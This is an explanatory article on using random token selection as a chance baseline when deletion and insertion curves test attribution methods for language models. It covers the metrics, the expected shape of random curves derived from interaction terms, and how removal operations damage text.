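# Random token selection as the chance baseline for attribution methods in language models

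## How deletion and insertion curves test token attributions

Random token selection is a control in tests of attribution methods, which score how much each part of a language model's input contributed to its output. The usual test removes parts of the input in order of score and records how much worse the model predicts its original output. Removing the same amount of input at random shows how much worse the predictions would get by chance. The design comes from research on image classifiers around 2015, and researchers now apply it to models that write text.

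### Tokens, predictions and scores

A language model reads and writes tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive model, the kind behind most chatbots, takes a sequence of tokens and computes, for every entry in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. As Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, set out, the probability of a whole response is the product of the next-token probabilities along it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$,

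$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can read off these factors, and can do so for any response, including one the model would never have chosen. So a researcher can damage a prompt and compute how probable the old response has become.

An attribution method assigns each token in a prompt a numerical score for a chosen output. Gradient methods compute how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The scores in *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), for instance, require a single backward pass through the network. Attention methods use the weights with which the model mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. Removal-based methods hide a token and measure how the output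 changes.

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of an attention method. The prompt contains a short passage about the Normans and the question of which country Normandy is in. Before the model has written its answer, the method gives the word "France" in the passage a high score.

Each family of attribution methods has weaknesses. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that attention weights can often change without much effect on the prediction, and that a token's gradient can be zero even when a larger change to that token would change the output. Removal is more direct but slow. AtMan, which suppresses the model's attention to one token at a time, needs a separate run for every input token. Different methods can therefore rank the tokens of the same text differently for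 the same model, and inspecting the rankings does not show which to believe.

### What makes a score faithful

An attribution is faithful to the extent that its scores agree with what the model used. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is agreement with the human marks. An attribution can be plausible without being faithful. On articles about medical trials, attention scores matched the marked evidence far better than gradient scores did (0.506 against 0.016, on a measure with a maximum of 1). Yet removing the tokens that attention ranked highest did not change the classifier's confidence, while removing those the gradient ranked highest lowered it slightly. The classifier was weak, so this case is extreme, but the same kind of mismatch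 can occur with other classifiers. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognised the car by the road, an explanation that highlights the road is correct, even though it would fail a check against the outline of the car.

Nobody knows exactly which tokens a large model really used, so attribution scores can't be checked directly. One response is to require attribution methods to satisfy mathematical axioms. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) observe that even a useless method, such as giving every pixel of an image the same score, can satisfy several of the proposed axioms. They, like most of the literature, instead test the scores by changing the input. If the scores are faithful, removing the high-scored tokens should hurt the prediction a good deal, while removing the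 low-scored ones should hardly affect it.

### Building the curves

A deletion curve turns that expectation into a measurement.

1. Run the model on the full prompt, keep the output, and record its score, for example its log-probability.
2. Rank the input tokens by attribution score, highest first.
3. Remove the top share of them, say 5%.
4. Compute the score of the same output, given what remains of the prompt.
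5. Remove the next share and rescore, until some limit or until no removable tokens remain.

A deletion curve plots the output's score against the share of tokens removed. A token can be removed by cutting it out, zeroing its embedding or replacing it with another token, and the choice affects the result.

Holding the output fixed matters most when the output is a text. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) states that when the target is a span or a full output, the evaluation should perturb the prompt and rescore the original generation. The paper also calls for a clear distinction between the tokens eligible for removal and the context that stays fixed. In the Normandy example, one would normally remove words from the passage and leave the instructions unchanged.

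Because the output is fixed, the model rescores each answer token with the earlier answer tokens still in its context, and these may make that token predictable even without the prompt. After "Normandy is located in", for example, a model with general knowledge may well predict "France" without any passage. Removing a prompt token then lowers the probability only of answer tokens that the earlier ones do not already determine.

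An insertion curve starts from an input with all removable tokens gone. It shows the model's score for the same output after each step as the tokens are restored, from highest attribution score to lowest. The curve rises early if the ordering is good.

After $k$ steps, deletion has removed the top tokens from the prompt, while insertion has restored only those tokens, so the insertion curve is not simply the deletion curve reversed. If a passage names France twice and either mention is enough for the answer, the deletion curve doesn't drop until both mentions are gone, but the insertion curve jumps as soon as one is restored. A test that removes one token at a time also misses the importance of these mentions, since removing either one alone does no harm.

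Some choices in how a curve is built are easy to miss in the finished plot. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, ranks tokens by the absolute value of their scores. A token with a large negative score is therefore removed early, which may raise the output's probability. The paper also rescales each curve to run between 0 and 1 and replaces every point of the deletion curve with the lowest value reached so far. These steps make curves from different texts easy to average, but they erase any rise in the deletion curve.

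### From a curve to a number

Write $x^{(k)}$ for the prompt after $k$ removal steps, so that $x^{(0)}$ is the original. The log-probability drop after $k$ steps is

$$\Delta_k = \log p(y \mid x^{(0)}) - \log p(y \mid x^{(k)}).$$

It grows with the length of the output, because every output token adds a term. Perplexity averages the length away:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_k = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x^{(k)}, y_{<t})\right).$$

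A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with probability 1, and a perplexity of 10 means its average uncertainty was that of a uniform choice among ten tokens. Perplexity and $\Delta_k$ carry the same information, since $\mathrm{PPL}_k / \mathrm{PPL}_0 = \exp(\Delta_k / n)$.

If an output's four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4 on the full prompt, their product is 0.144 and the perplexity is 1.62. If the probabilities after a removal are 0.1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the product falls tenfold to 0.0144, a log-probability drop of 2.30, and the perplexity rises to 2.89. *Tracing the Evidence* plots one divided by the perplexity, which is 0.62 before the removal and 0.35 after.

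To compare methods, researchers usually boil the curve down to one figure. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For a score $f$ and $K$ removal steps,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right],$$

averaged over all the inputs in a dataset. This is the starting score minus the average height of the curve's points, so a large AOPC and a small area under the curve are the same finding.

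The score depends on where removal stops and how the steps are spaced. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Four of these five points are at or below 20%, which favours methods that find a few decisive words. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, reports an image experiment in which Integrated Gradients produced by far the steepest early fall but then levelled off. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. A method with this pattern can rank higher if the curve stops early. Tomsett and colleagues found AOPC statistically unreliable when applied to individual explanations, so a method with a good average over a dataset may still have ranked the tokens of a particular text badly.

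Two measures common in language research are single points on these curves. Let $r$ be the set of top-ranked tokens and $p(c \mid x)$ the probability of the class $c$ that the model predicted on the full input. Then, in the definitions of DeYoung and colleagues,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid r).$$

Comprehensiveness is how far the deletion curve has dropped, at one point, from the model's confidence on the whole text. Sufficiency is how far the insertion curve is still below that confidence at one point, so a low value is good despite the name. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident with the selected tokens alone than with the whole text. DeYoung and colleagues set the size of $r$ to the average length of the evidence that people marked in each dataset. They also average both measures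 over the five removal shares and call the result AOPC, so a "comprehensiveness" score in their tables summarizes a curve.

### Which direction is better

Sufficiency is one of several metrics that papers define differently. Tomsett and colleagues found little consistency in how papers calculate these metrics, and papers also differ on whether a high or low score is better. Petsiuk and colleagues plot the probability of the predicted class, so a good method has a small area under its deletion curve and a large one under its insertion curve. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses the same two names but plots how often the predicted class flips to another, so a good method has a large deletion area and a small insertion area. Perplexity curves also run in the opposite direction to probability curves, because perplexity rises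 as prediction gets worse.

| Quantity | Removing highest-scored tokens first | Keeping or restoring highest-scored tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the probability curve (Petsiuk and colleagues) | lower is better | higher is better |
| AOPC on the class score (Samek and colleagues) | higher is better | not used |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency (DeYoung and colleagues) | higher is better | lower is better |
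| Area under the flip-probability curve (*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*) | higher is better | lower is better |
| Area under the perplexity curve (Lan and colleagues) | higher is better | not used |

A reader who meets a bare "deletion score" has to find out what is on the vertical axis before the number means anything.

### Three orderings on one plot

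A single deletion curve is hard to judge, so papers often plot it alongside others. Lan and colleagues compared three orderings of the same tokens: highest score first, lowest score first, and random. They ran Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, with passages averaging 169 tokens. They hid 0, 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20% of each passage by blocking the model's attention to those tokens.

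They then divide each curve by its own starting value. If $v(s, \pi)$ is the model's performance after hiding a share $s$ under the ordering $\pi$, the plotted value is

$$c(s, \pi) = \frac{v(s, \pi)}{v(0, \pi)}.$$

All curves now start at 1, however difficult the text is. Dividing the area under each curve by 20%, the maximum share of tokens hidden, gives the curve's average height. A value of 1 means that hiding tokens changed nothing on average.

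AttnLRP passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. Average perplexity was 1.120 times its starting value when the highest-scored tokens were removed first, and 0.994 times when the lowest-scored were removed first. The order of removal also affected ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the original answer, which was 0.609 for highest-first removal and 0.932 for lowest-first.

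The perplexity figures need careful interpretation because Lan and colleagues have the model generate a new answer after each removal and measure the perplexity of that answer, whereas the procedure described above would rescore the original one. A model can assign high probability to a wrong answer, which may partly explain why perplexity changed by only 12% while the overlap with the original answer fell by 39%.

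Their summary measure, symmetric relevance gain, is the lowest-first area minus the highest-first area. As a control, they compute the same difference between two independent random orderings, and it is within about 0.01 of zero on every measure, as it should be. But they do not report the area of the random curve, which would have been the most informative number for some methods. Hiding the tokens that AtMan ranked lowest reduced ROUGE-L by 16% on average, while hiding the ones it ranked highest reduced it by 22%, so much of the 22% drop may have little to do with AtMan's ranking.

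### Where the random comparison came from

The first deletion tests of this kind worked on pixels. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) took images of handwritten digits and flipped pixels between black and white. Flipping the highest-scored pixels first quickly destroyed the prediction, while flipping pixels with scores near zero destroyed it much more slowly. One of their plots compares flipping randomly picked pixels with flipping the near-zero ones, though they say little about the comparison.

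Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs, overwriting small squares with random colours until 15.7% of the image was gone. They plotted the AOPC of every method relative to that of a random ordering. On one of three datasets, scores based on plain gradients did worse than random. Ranking the methods only against each other would have shown that gradients came last, but not that they did worse than chance.

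Arras, Horn and colleagues extended the test to text the following year in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016). They used a network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic, and deleted words by setting their vectors to zero. On posts the network had classified correctly, they deleted the highest-scored words first, and accuracy fell. On posts it had misclassified, they deleted the lowest-scored words first, and accuracy rose, because the method they favoured gives negative scores to words that are evidence against the true topic. For both experiments, they also plotted a curve for random deletion, averaged over ten runs. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) repeated the design for sentiment and described random deletion as "an uninformative variant for comparison".

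The comparison did not become universal. Petsiuk and colleagues, who named the deletion and insertion metrics, compared four attribution methods but included no random ordering. Their deletion scores on one image classifier ran from 0.108 to 0.142, where lower is better, but readers can't tell from the table whether 0.142 is a good score. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) added a random row to an insertion table, which showed that occlusion, a long-established method that covers patches of the image, did worse than random selection on one classifier. Occlusion scored 0.154 and random selection 0.233, where higher is better.

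For text, DeYoung and colleagues report random scores for every dataset "as a point of reference". On FEVER, where a model decides whether a source supports a claim, removing the tokens that attention ranked highest lowered the predicted class's probability by an average of 0.037, while removing random tokens lowered it by 0.034. A deletion curve for attention alone would show only the first drop, not how much of it any removal of the same size would have caused. The drop could then look like modest evidence that attention had found tokens that mattered to the prediction.

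## What a random ordering tests and what its expected curve looks like

In the FEVER example, removing random tokens lowered the classifier's confidence almost as much as removing the tokens that attention ranked highest. To judge such a comparison, we need to know which hypothesis the random tokens represent and how much we should expect confidence to fall when we remove them.

### The null hypothesis

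The null hypothesis is that the ranking carries no information about which tokens the model's score depends on. For a fixed model, prompt, output and removal operation, $v(S)$ is the score the model gives the output when the set $S$ of tokens remains in the prompt. The $n$ removable tokens can be removed one at a time in $n!$ orderings, and the deletion curve for an ordering lists the scores from the full prompt to the empty one. Under the null hypothesis, the method's ordering is no better than one drawn uniformly at random from these $n!$, so its curve should look like a typical curve from such draws.

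In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) likewise ask whether the set of tokens a method selects is more important to the model than a randomly selected set. They insist on this comparison because removing almost any tokens degrades the output, so random tokens can also get high raw scores.

A ranking that puts the least important tokens first carries as much information as one that puts the most important first, but its deletion curve lies above the random curve instead of below it. A curve far worse than random is therefore also evidence against the null hypothesis, although it doesn't show that the method works well.

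An ordering may beat a random one without using any information from the model. For example, a rule that ranks names and numbers ahead of "the" and "of" may well do so, because predictions often depend more on content words than on function words.

### What the random baseline is not

Many papers use the word "baseline" for the value that replaces a removed token or pixel. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) uses it this way and argues that the ranking of attribution methods on deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on the choice of this value. In an example from Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, the area under the deletion curve for one photograph of an albatross was 0.270 when black replaced the deleted pixels and 0.981 when a blurred copy of the image did. A replacement value can itself be random, as when Samek and colleagues overwrote squares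 of an image with random colours, but this is not a random baseline if the attribution scores decide which squares are replaced first.

The lowest-first ordering that Lan and colleagues plotted beside the random one is the method's own ranking reversed. If the ranking is informative, removing the lowest-scored tokens first preserves the prediction longer than random removal does, so the distance between the highest-first and lowest-first curves overstates the gap between highest-first and random. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) points out that, with a single removal operation, lowest-first deletion passes through the same inputs as highest-first insertion, in reverse, which makes a lowest-first curve an insertion test of the method rather than a control for it.

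Randomising the model's weights is a different control, which tests whether attribution scores depend on what the model learned. Researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers, rerun the attribution method and check that its scores change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparisons of this kind because many techniques produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks. A random ordering instead keeps the trained model and replaces the attribution method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the weight check as necessary but not sufficient. A method that returned a different arbitrary ranking for every network would pass the check and still score at chance on a deletion curve.

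### Splitting the score into groups of tokens

How fast the random curve falls depends on how the tokens' contributions combine. One can write any score function as a sum of terms $m(u)$, one for each group $u$ of tokens inside the kept set:

$$v(S) = \sum_{u \subseteq S} m(u), \qquad m(u) = \sum_{T \subseteq u} (-1)^{|u|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

where $|u|$ is the number of tokens in the group. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives both formulas and calls the terms Möbius coefficients. They are also known as Harsanyi dividends, as *SPEX* (2025) notes.

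The term for the empty group is the score of the emptied prompt. For a single token, $m(\{A\}) = v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing)$, which is what A adds on its own. For a pair,

$$m(\{A,B\}) = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

which is what the two add together beyond what they add separately. It is positive if the tokens need each other and negative if they duplicate each other. In the passage that names France twice, each mention has a positive term of its own, and the pair has a negative term that stops the evidence from counting twice.

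The decomposition assumes nothing about the model. A prompt of 20 tokens has over a million possible groups, but most of them seem to contribute almost nothing. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) decomposed the log-odds that open models, including several Qwen and Llama versions, gave to a target token. They typically found 50 to 150 groups with a noticeable effect per prompt. They distinguish AND groups, which take effect only if all members are present, from OR groups, for which any one member is enough. In one prompt, "strong" and "spatial" formed an AND group that raised the score of "variation" by 0.87. In another, the presence of either "fly" or "airspace" lowered the score of "rules" by 0.53. An AND group is a single term $m(u)$, while an OR group translates into several terms with alternating signs, as in the France example.

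### The expected curve and its area

Now delete the tokens in random order. The term $m(u)$ counts towards the score while every member of $u$ is still in the prompt, and drops out when the first member goes. After $k$ deletions, the chance that the group is intact is the share of all $k$-token deletions that miss it, so the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[v_k] = \sum_{u} m(u)\, \frac{\binom{n-|u|}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

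In a long text, the fraction is close to $(1-s)^{|u|}$, where $s = k/n$ is the share of tokens removed. If 10% of the tokens are removed at random, a single token survives with probability 0.90, a group of five survives intact with probability 0.59, and a group of ten with probability 0.35. So a model that relies on long, unbroken phrases can lose much of its score when only a small share of tokens is removed at random.

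For the area, add up the scores after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $n$ deletions. If the first member of $u$ goes at the $j$-th deletion, the term counts at exactly $j$ points, from 0 to $j-1$ deletions. The members of $u$ fall at random places in the ordering, and by symmetry the gaps before, between and after them are equally long on average. The first member therefore goes, on average, at deletion number $(n+1)/(|u|+1)$, and

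$$\mathbb{E}[\text{area}] = \sum_{u} m(u)\, \frac{n+1}{|u|+1}.$$

The term for the empty group contributes at all $n+1$ points. Dividing the expected area by $n+1$ gives the average height of the random curve. Subtracting that height from the starting score gives the AOPC of a random ordering over the full range.

Hama and colleagues arrive at the same result from the opposite end. They define the area as the same sum of $n+1$ scores, but they start from one input and switch its features one by one to those of another. A group's term then takes effect when its last member switches. They prove that the last member's expected position is $|u|(n+1)/(|u|+1)$, so the term counts, on average, at

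$$(n+1) - \frac{|u|(n+1)}{|u|+1} = \frac{n+1}{|u|+1}$$

points. The agreement is no accident, since a random insertion ordering is a random deletion ordering read backwards. With the same removal operation, the random insertion and deletion curves are mirror images with the same expected area.

The curves for all orderings meet where no tokens have been removed and where all have been removed. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies a deletion test to weather and climate models, therefore leaves both points out of its AOPC. Leaving them out of the sum changes every ordering's area by the same amount, so the difference between a method's area and the random ordering's area stays the same.

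### Four tokens

In this example, a prompt has four removable tokens, A, B, C and D, and the output's score is 4 on the full prompt and 0 on the empty one. C and D never affect the score. The table gives the expected random curve for three ways the score might depend on A and B, and the areas for random, best and worst deletion orders.

| Dependence on A and B | Random curve | Random area | Best order | Worst order |
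|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: A adds 3, B adds 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Redundant: either one gives the full 4 | 4, 4, 3.33, 2, 0 | 13.33 | 8 | 16 |
| Joint: 4 if both are present, otherwise 0 | 4, 2, 0.67, 0, 0 | 6.67 | 4 | 12 |

In the additive case, the only terms are $m(\{A\}) = 3$ and $m(\{B\}) = 1$, so the formula gives $5 \times (3/2 + 1/2) = 10$. Each random deletion removes a quarter of the total on average. The best order deletes A and then B, which produces the curve 4, 1, 0, 0, 0. The worst order deletes C, D, B and then A, which produces 4, 4, 4, 3, 0.

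The random curve would be the same straight line if A and B added 2 each, or if all four tokens added 1 each, so it doesn't show how concentrated the importance is. Concentration affects how far below the line a good order can get. If all four tokens add 1, every order gives an area of 10 and no ranking can beat chance.

In the redundant case, $m(\{A\}) = m(\{B\}) = 4$ and $m(\{A,B\}) = -4$, so the expected area is $5 \times (2 + 2 - 4/3) = 13.33$. The score stays at 4 until both tokens are deleted, then drops to 0. The probability that both are gone is 1/6 after two random deletions and 1/2 after three, so the expected curve has heights 3.33 and 2 at those points. No individual ordering passes through 3.33, because the smooth curve is an average over many orderings that each drop from 4 to 0 in a single step.

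The joint case has a single term, $m(\{A,B\}) = 4$, so the expected area is $5 \times 4/3 = 6.67$. Half the time, the first deletion removes A or B, which eliminates the whole score.

The first step of the random curve equals the average effect of removing one token from the full prompt. This is 1 in the additive case, 0 in the redundant case and 2 in the joint case. Removing each token on its own would therefore give A and B no credit in the redundant case, as with the two mentions of France.

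A deletion area can only be interpreted alongside the random area for the same text. For example, an area of 8 is the best any order can achieve in the redundant case, but it is worse than chance in the joint case.

If any one of $r$ tokens is enough for the full score, the average height of the random curve is $r/(r+1)$ of that score. If the model needs all $r$, it is $1/(r+1)$. The difference grows with $r$, and for nine tokens the averages are 90% and 10%.

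### Measuring from a straight line

For an additive score, the random curve is a straight line from the full prompt's score to the empty prompt's score. Hama and colleagues take this line as their reference. For insertion they report the area of the curve above the line, and for deletion the area of the curve below it, so a good method gets a positive number on both. For a random ordering, the expected area above the line is

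$$\frac{n+1}{2} \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} \frac{1-|u|}{1+|u|}\, m(u).$$

Single tokens contribute nothing to this sum, and every larger group contributes with the sign opposite to its own. For four tokens, the sum is 0 in the additive case, +3.33 in the redundant case and −3.33 in the joint case. The expected insertion and deletion areas of a random ordering add up to zero whatever the interactions, because both measure the same average curve from opposite sides of the line.

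They tested this on tables of numbers. One network estimated house prices in Bangalore, and another predicted a quantity called invariant mass from 16 measurements of a pair of electrons. In each test, they replaced the features of one record, step by step, with those of a reference record. When they chose reference records that resembled the originals, the areas for random orderings were close to zero. On the housing data, these were −0.020 for insertion and −0.023 for deletion, while Kernel SHAP, the best method overall, reached 0.628 and 0.423. Plain gradients did worse than random on both tests, at −0.093 and −0.098.

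When they paired the electron records completely at random, the areas for random orderings were no longer zero. They were +3.795 for insertion and −3.797 for deletion, opposite and almost equal, as the theory requires. Plain gradients scored +1.707 for insertion, which is above the straight line but less than half the random score. Input times gradient, a variant that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, scored only +1.839 for deletion, but this was 5.6 points better than random. The straight line is the chance level only if interactions cancel, and running random orderings tests whether they do.

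### Why the random curve is not a fixed floor

A random curve above the straight line indicates that, on balance, the tokens duplicate each other, and a curve below it indicates that they depend on each other. The random baseline therefore shows how much redundancy the prompt contains for a particular model and output, and it can change if either the prompt or the model changes.

Only the total of the terms at each group size affects the expected curve, so positive and negative terms for groups of the same size can cancel out. Lou and colleagues found substantial cancellation of this kind among the groups that two models do not share. The random curve can therefore be straight even when there are many strong interactions.

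The expected curve is also smoother than the curve for any single ordering. It is a polynomial in the share of tokens removed, and its degree is at most the size of the largest group of tokens whose interaction affects the output. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that functions built from a few, mostly small groups fit language-model outputs well, and that when a larger group matters, its subsets usually matter too. For such a model, the expected curve should bend gradually even where the curves for individual orderings drop suddenly.

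Whether tokens look redundant also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose two tokens each add 3 to the log-odds of an answer, so their effects are additive on that scale. If the answer starts at even odds, its probability is 0.5 with neither token, 0.953 with one and 0.998 with both, so either token appears to be nearly enough. If the log-odds start at −6, the probabilities are 0.002, 0.047 and 0.5, and each token appears to have little effect without the other. Hama and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression, which is additive in log-odds but has interactions of every order in probability. Random curves of probabilities and log-probabilities for the same texts may therefore bend in different directions.

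The model's response to a damaged input, $v(S)$, may also be erratic. With randomly paired electron records, Hama and colleagues found one pair whose insertion area exceeded 150, in a dataset where the predicted quantity ranges from 2 to 110. They traced it to an extreme response to artificial records along the path that combined features of two different collisions. Such responses can push the random curve above the line even without redundancy in the ordinary sense.

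*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) measures how much the random baseline for image classifiers changes with the details of the test. The baseline is defined as the expected area over uniformly random orderings of image patches. The choice of replacement for the hidden patches had the largest effect, with a typical variation of 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical variation was 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the choice of model and 0.037 for the shape of the patches.

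Two of the models tested had the same architecture and differed only in training. When flat colour covered large parts of the image, one quickly stopped predicting the correct class, while the other remained confident, apparently because its training had taught it to ignore blank patches. An area under the deletion curve that was good for one model could have been worse than chance for the other.

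### What beating random leaves open

Even in the four-token example, it is easy to beat the average random ordering. In the additive case, an order's area is three times A's position plus B's position. Ten of the 24 possible orders have an area below the random average of 10, but only two of those ten delete A first and B second. These two have the best possible area, 5, so a random order achieves it one time in twelve. The order B, A, C, D has an area of 7, although it deletes the two important tokens in the wrong order. A, C, D, B also has an area of 7, although it places B after two tokens that have no effect.

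Other tests are needed to establish that the top tokens are the right ones, or in the right order. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed some for methods such as SHAP and LIME, whose scores vary from run to run because they rely on random sampling. Their tests check, with a bounded error rate, whether the $K$ highest-ranked features would still be on top without the sampling noise. A ranking could pass these tests and still fail to beat a random ordering if the method consistently picked tokens that the model hardly uses.

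A larger gap over random does not always mean better scores, either. Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit, split each $m(u)$ equally among the members of $u$. Hama and colleagues construct a case with three features in which sorting by Shapley value does not give the best insertion curve. Suppose the features add 3, 2 and 1 on their own, and the first two overlap by 1.5. The Shapley values are then 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the features in that order gives an area of 11, while swapping the last two gives 11.5. The random average is 10, so both orders beat chance, but the one that contradicts the Shapley values beats it by more. Because the second feature partly repeats what the first has already contributed, delaying it increases the area under the insertion curve. A Shapley value instead averages a feature's contribution over all possible orders.

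Sometimes no single ranking is best at every point of the curve. Suppose token C adds 1 on its own, while A and B add 4 together and nothing separately. The best single token to keep is C, but the best pair is A and B, so a ranking that starts with C can't have the best pair as its top two. Møller and colleagues show that a ranking can pick the best set at every size if each best set contains the next smaller one, a condition they call monotonicity and consider unrealistic for many real models. When this condition fails, the same ranking can do well with 5% of tokens kept and poorly with 20%.

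Deletion curves also do not test the size of the scores. The curve is the same whether the method gives A three times or three hundred times as much credit as B, as long as A ranks ahead of B and B ahead of the rest.

Failing to beat random is also ambiguous, because even a good ranking can do little better than random when the evidence is spread evenly over the input. Samek and colleagues found a much smaller gap over random on two datasets of cluttered scenes than on photographs of objects, and attributed this to the cluttered scenes containing evidence almost everywhere.

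Redundancy can make a partly correct ranking score worse than chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term overdetermination for cases in which several causes are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so that incompatible explanations can fit equally well. In the redundant four-token case, a method that gives all the credit to A and ranks B last has correctly found a token that suffices for the output. But its deletion curve stays at 4 until the final step, so its area is 16, which is the worst possible and well above the 13.33 expected from a random ordering. On the insertion test, where high is good, the same ranking also has an area of 16, which is the best possible.

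## What the random control has to match

In the four-token examples, removing a token only removed its evidence, but removing tokens from a real prompt also breaks the text. Cutting "region" and "north" from "Normandy is a region in the north of France" leaves "Normandy is a in the of France", which still names the country but resembles little of the model's training text. That mismatch alone may lower the model's confidence in its answer.

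### Lost evidence and damaged text

Write $D = E + G$ for the drop at some point on a deletion curve, where $E$ comes from lost evidence and $G$ from damage to the text. The gap between a method and random selection is then

$$D_{\text{method}} - D_{\text{random}} = (E_{\text{method}} - E_{\text{random}}) + (G_{\text{method}} - G_{\text{random}}).$$

Only the first bracket is relevant to the attribution scores. Subtracting the random curve isolates that bracket if ranked and random removal do equal damage. If random removal does more damage, a good method can look no better than chance, and if it does less, a worthless method can look good. The split is a simplification, because nobody can observe $E$ and $G$ separately and broken text may also change how the model uses the remaining evidence.

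The worry about $G$ is called the out-of-distribution objection. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) lists erratic predictions and inflated confidence among the effects of zeroed embeddings and mask tokens, the placeholders for hidden words. Inflated confidence would make $G$ negative, so damage can also raise a curve.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) replaced every token of a text with the mask token, so that only the text's length remained. A classifier should then predict the most common class. Classifiers built in the usual way from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words, did worse than they would have by always predicting that class.

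Random perturbation can also change a model's prediction long before the input is empty. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) shows photographs with random pixels deleted or blurred but most of the content still visible. Image classifiers changed their predictions on these photographs, sometimes to classes unrelated to the picture.

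### The same removal operation

Different ways of removing a token do different kinds of damage. Deleting a token shifts every later token to a new position and can change how the text divides into tokens, which is why Lan and colleagues blocked attention instead. Zeroing an embedding keeps the positions but gives the model a vector that stands for no word. *Tracing the Evidence* replaces question tokens with the padding token, a filler normally used to make texts in a batch equally long. Infill uses a second model to write plausible words into the gap.

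Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared several ways of altering sentences from film reviews. They removed the 10 to 50% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, then counted how often the model under test assigned the result a lower probability than it assigned 99% of the original sentences. The table gives these rates for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, with one column for each way of choosing the tokens.

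| Removal operation | Gradient norm | Erasure | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the tokens out | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Block attention to them | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Replace with a mask token | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Replace with an unknown-word token | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Infill by GPT-J | 8.3% | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| Infill by Pythia-1.4B | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

These rates measure how unusual the text is for the model, not how often its answer is wrong. A mask token is improbable anywhere in ordinary prose, so rates near 100% are almost guaranteed.

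The rankings of attribution methods are more direct evidence. For the instruction-tuned model, they agreed closely only among the infill operations. For a copy of Gemma that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh fine-tuned for the task, the rankings agreed across all operations, and the test flagged at most 2.3% of the damaged sentences. Damage therefore seems to be a bigger problem for general-purpose models than for classifiers fine-tuned on the task.

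*Back to the Baseline* reports similar instability for images. It compared more than 15 attribution methods on one classifier, using over 2,000 photographs and replacements that included black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels.

According to the paper, the problem arises even in a linear score, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Replacing feature $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers this score by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. If the replacement is zero, the drop is $w_i x_i$, and the best deletion order sorts features by that product. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and input times gradient all produce this order.

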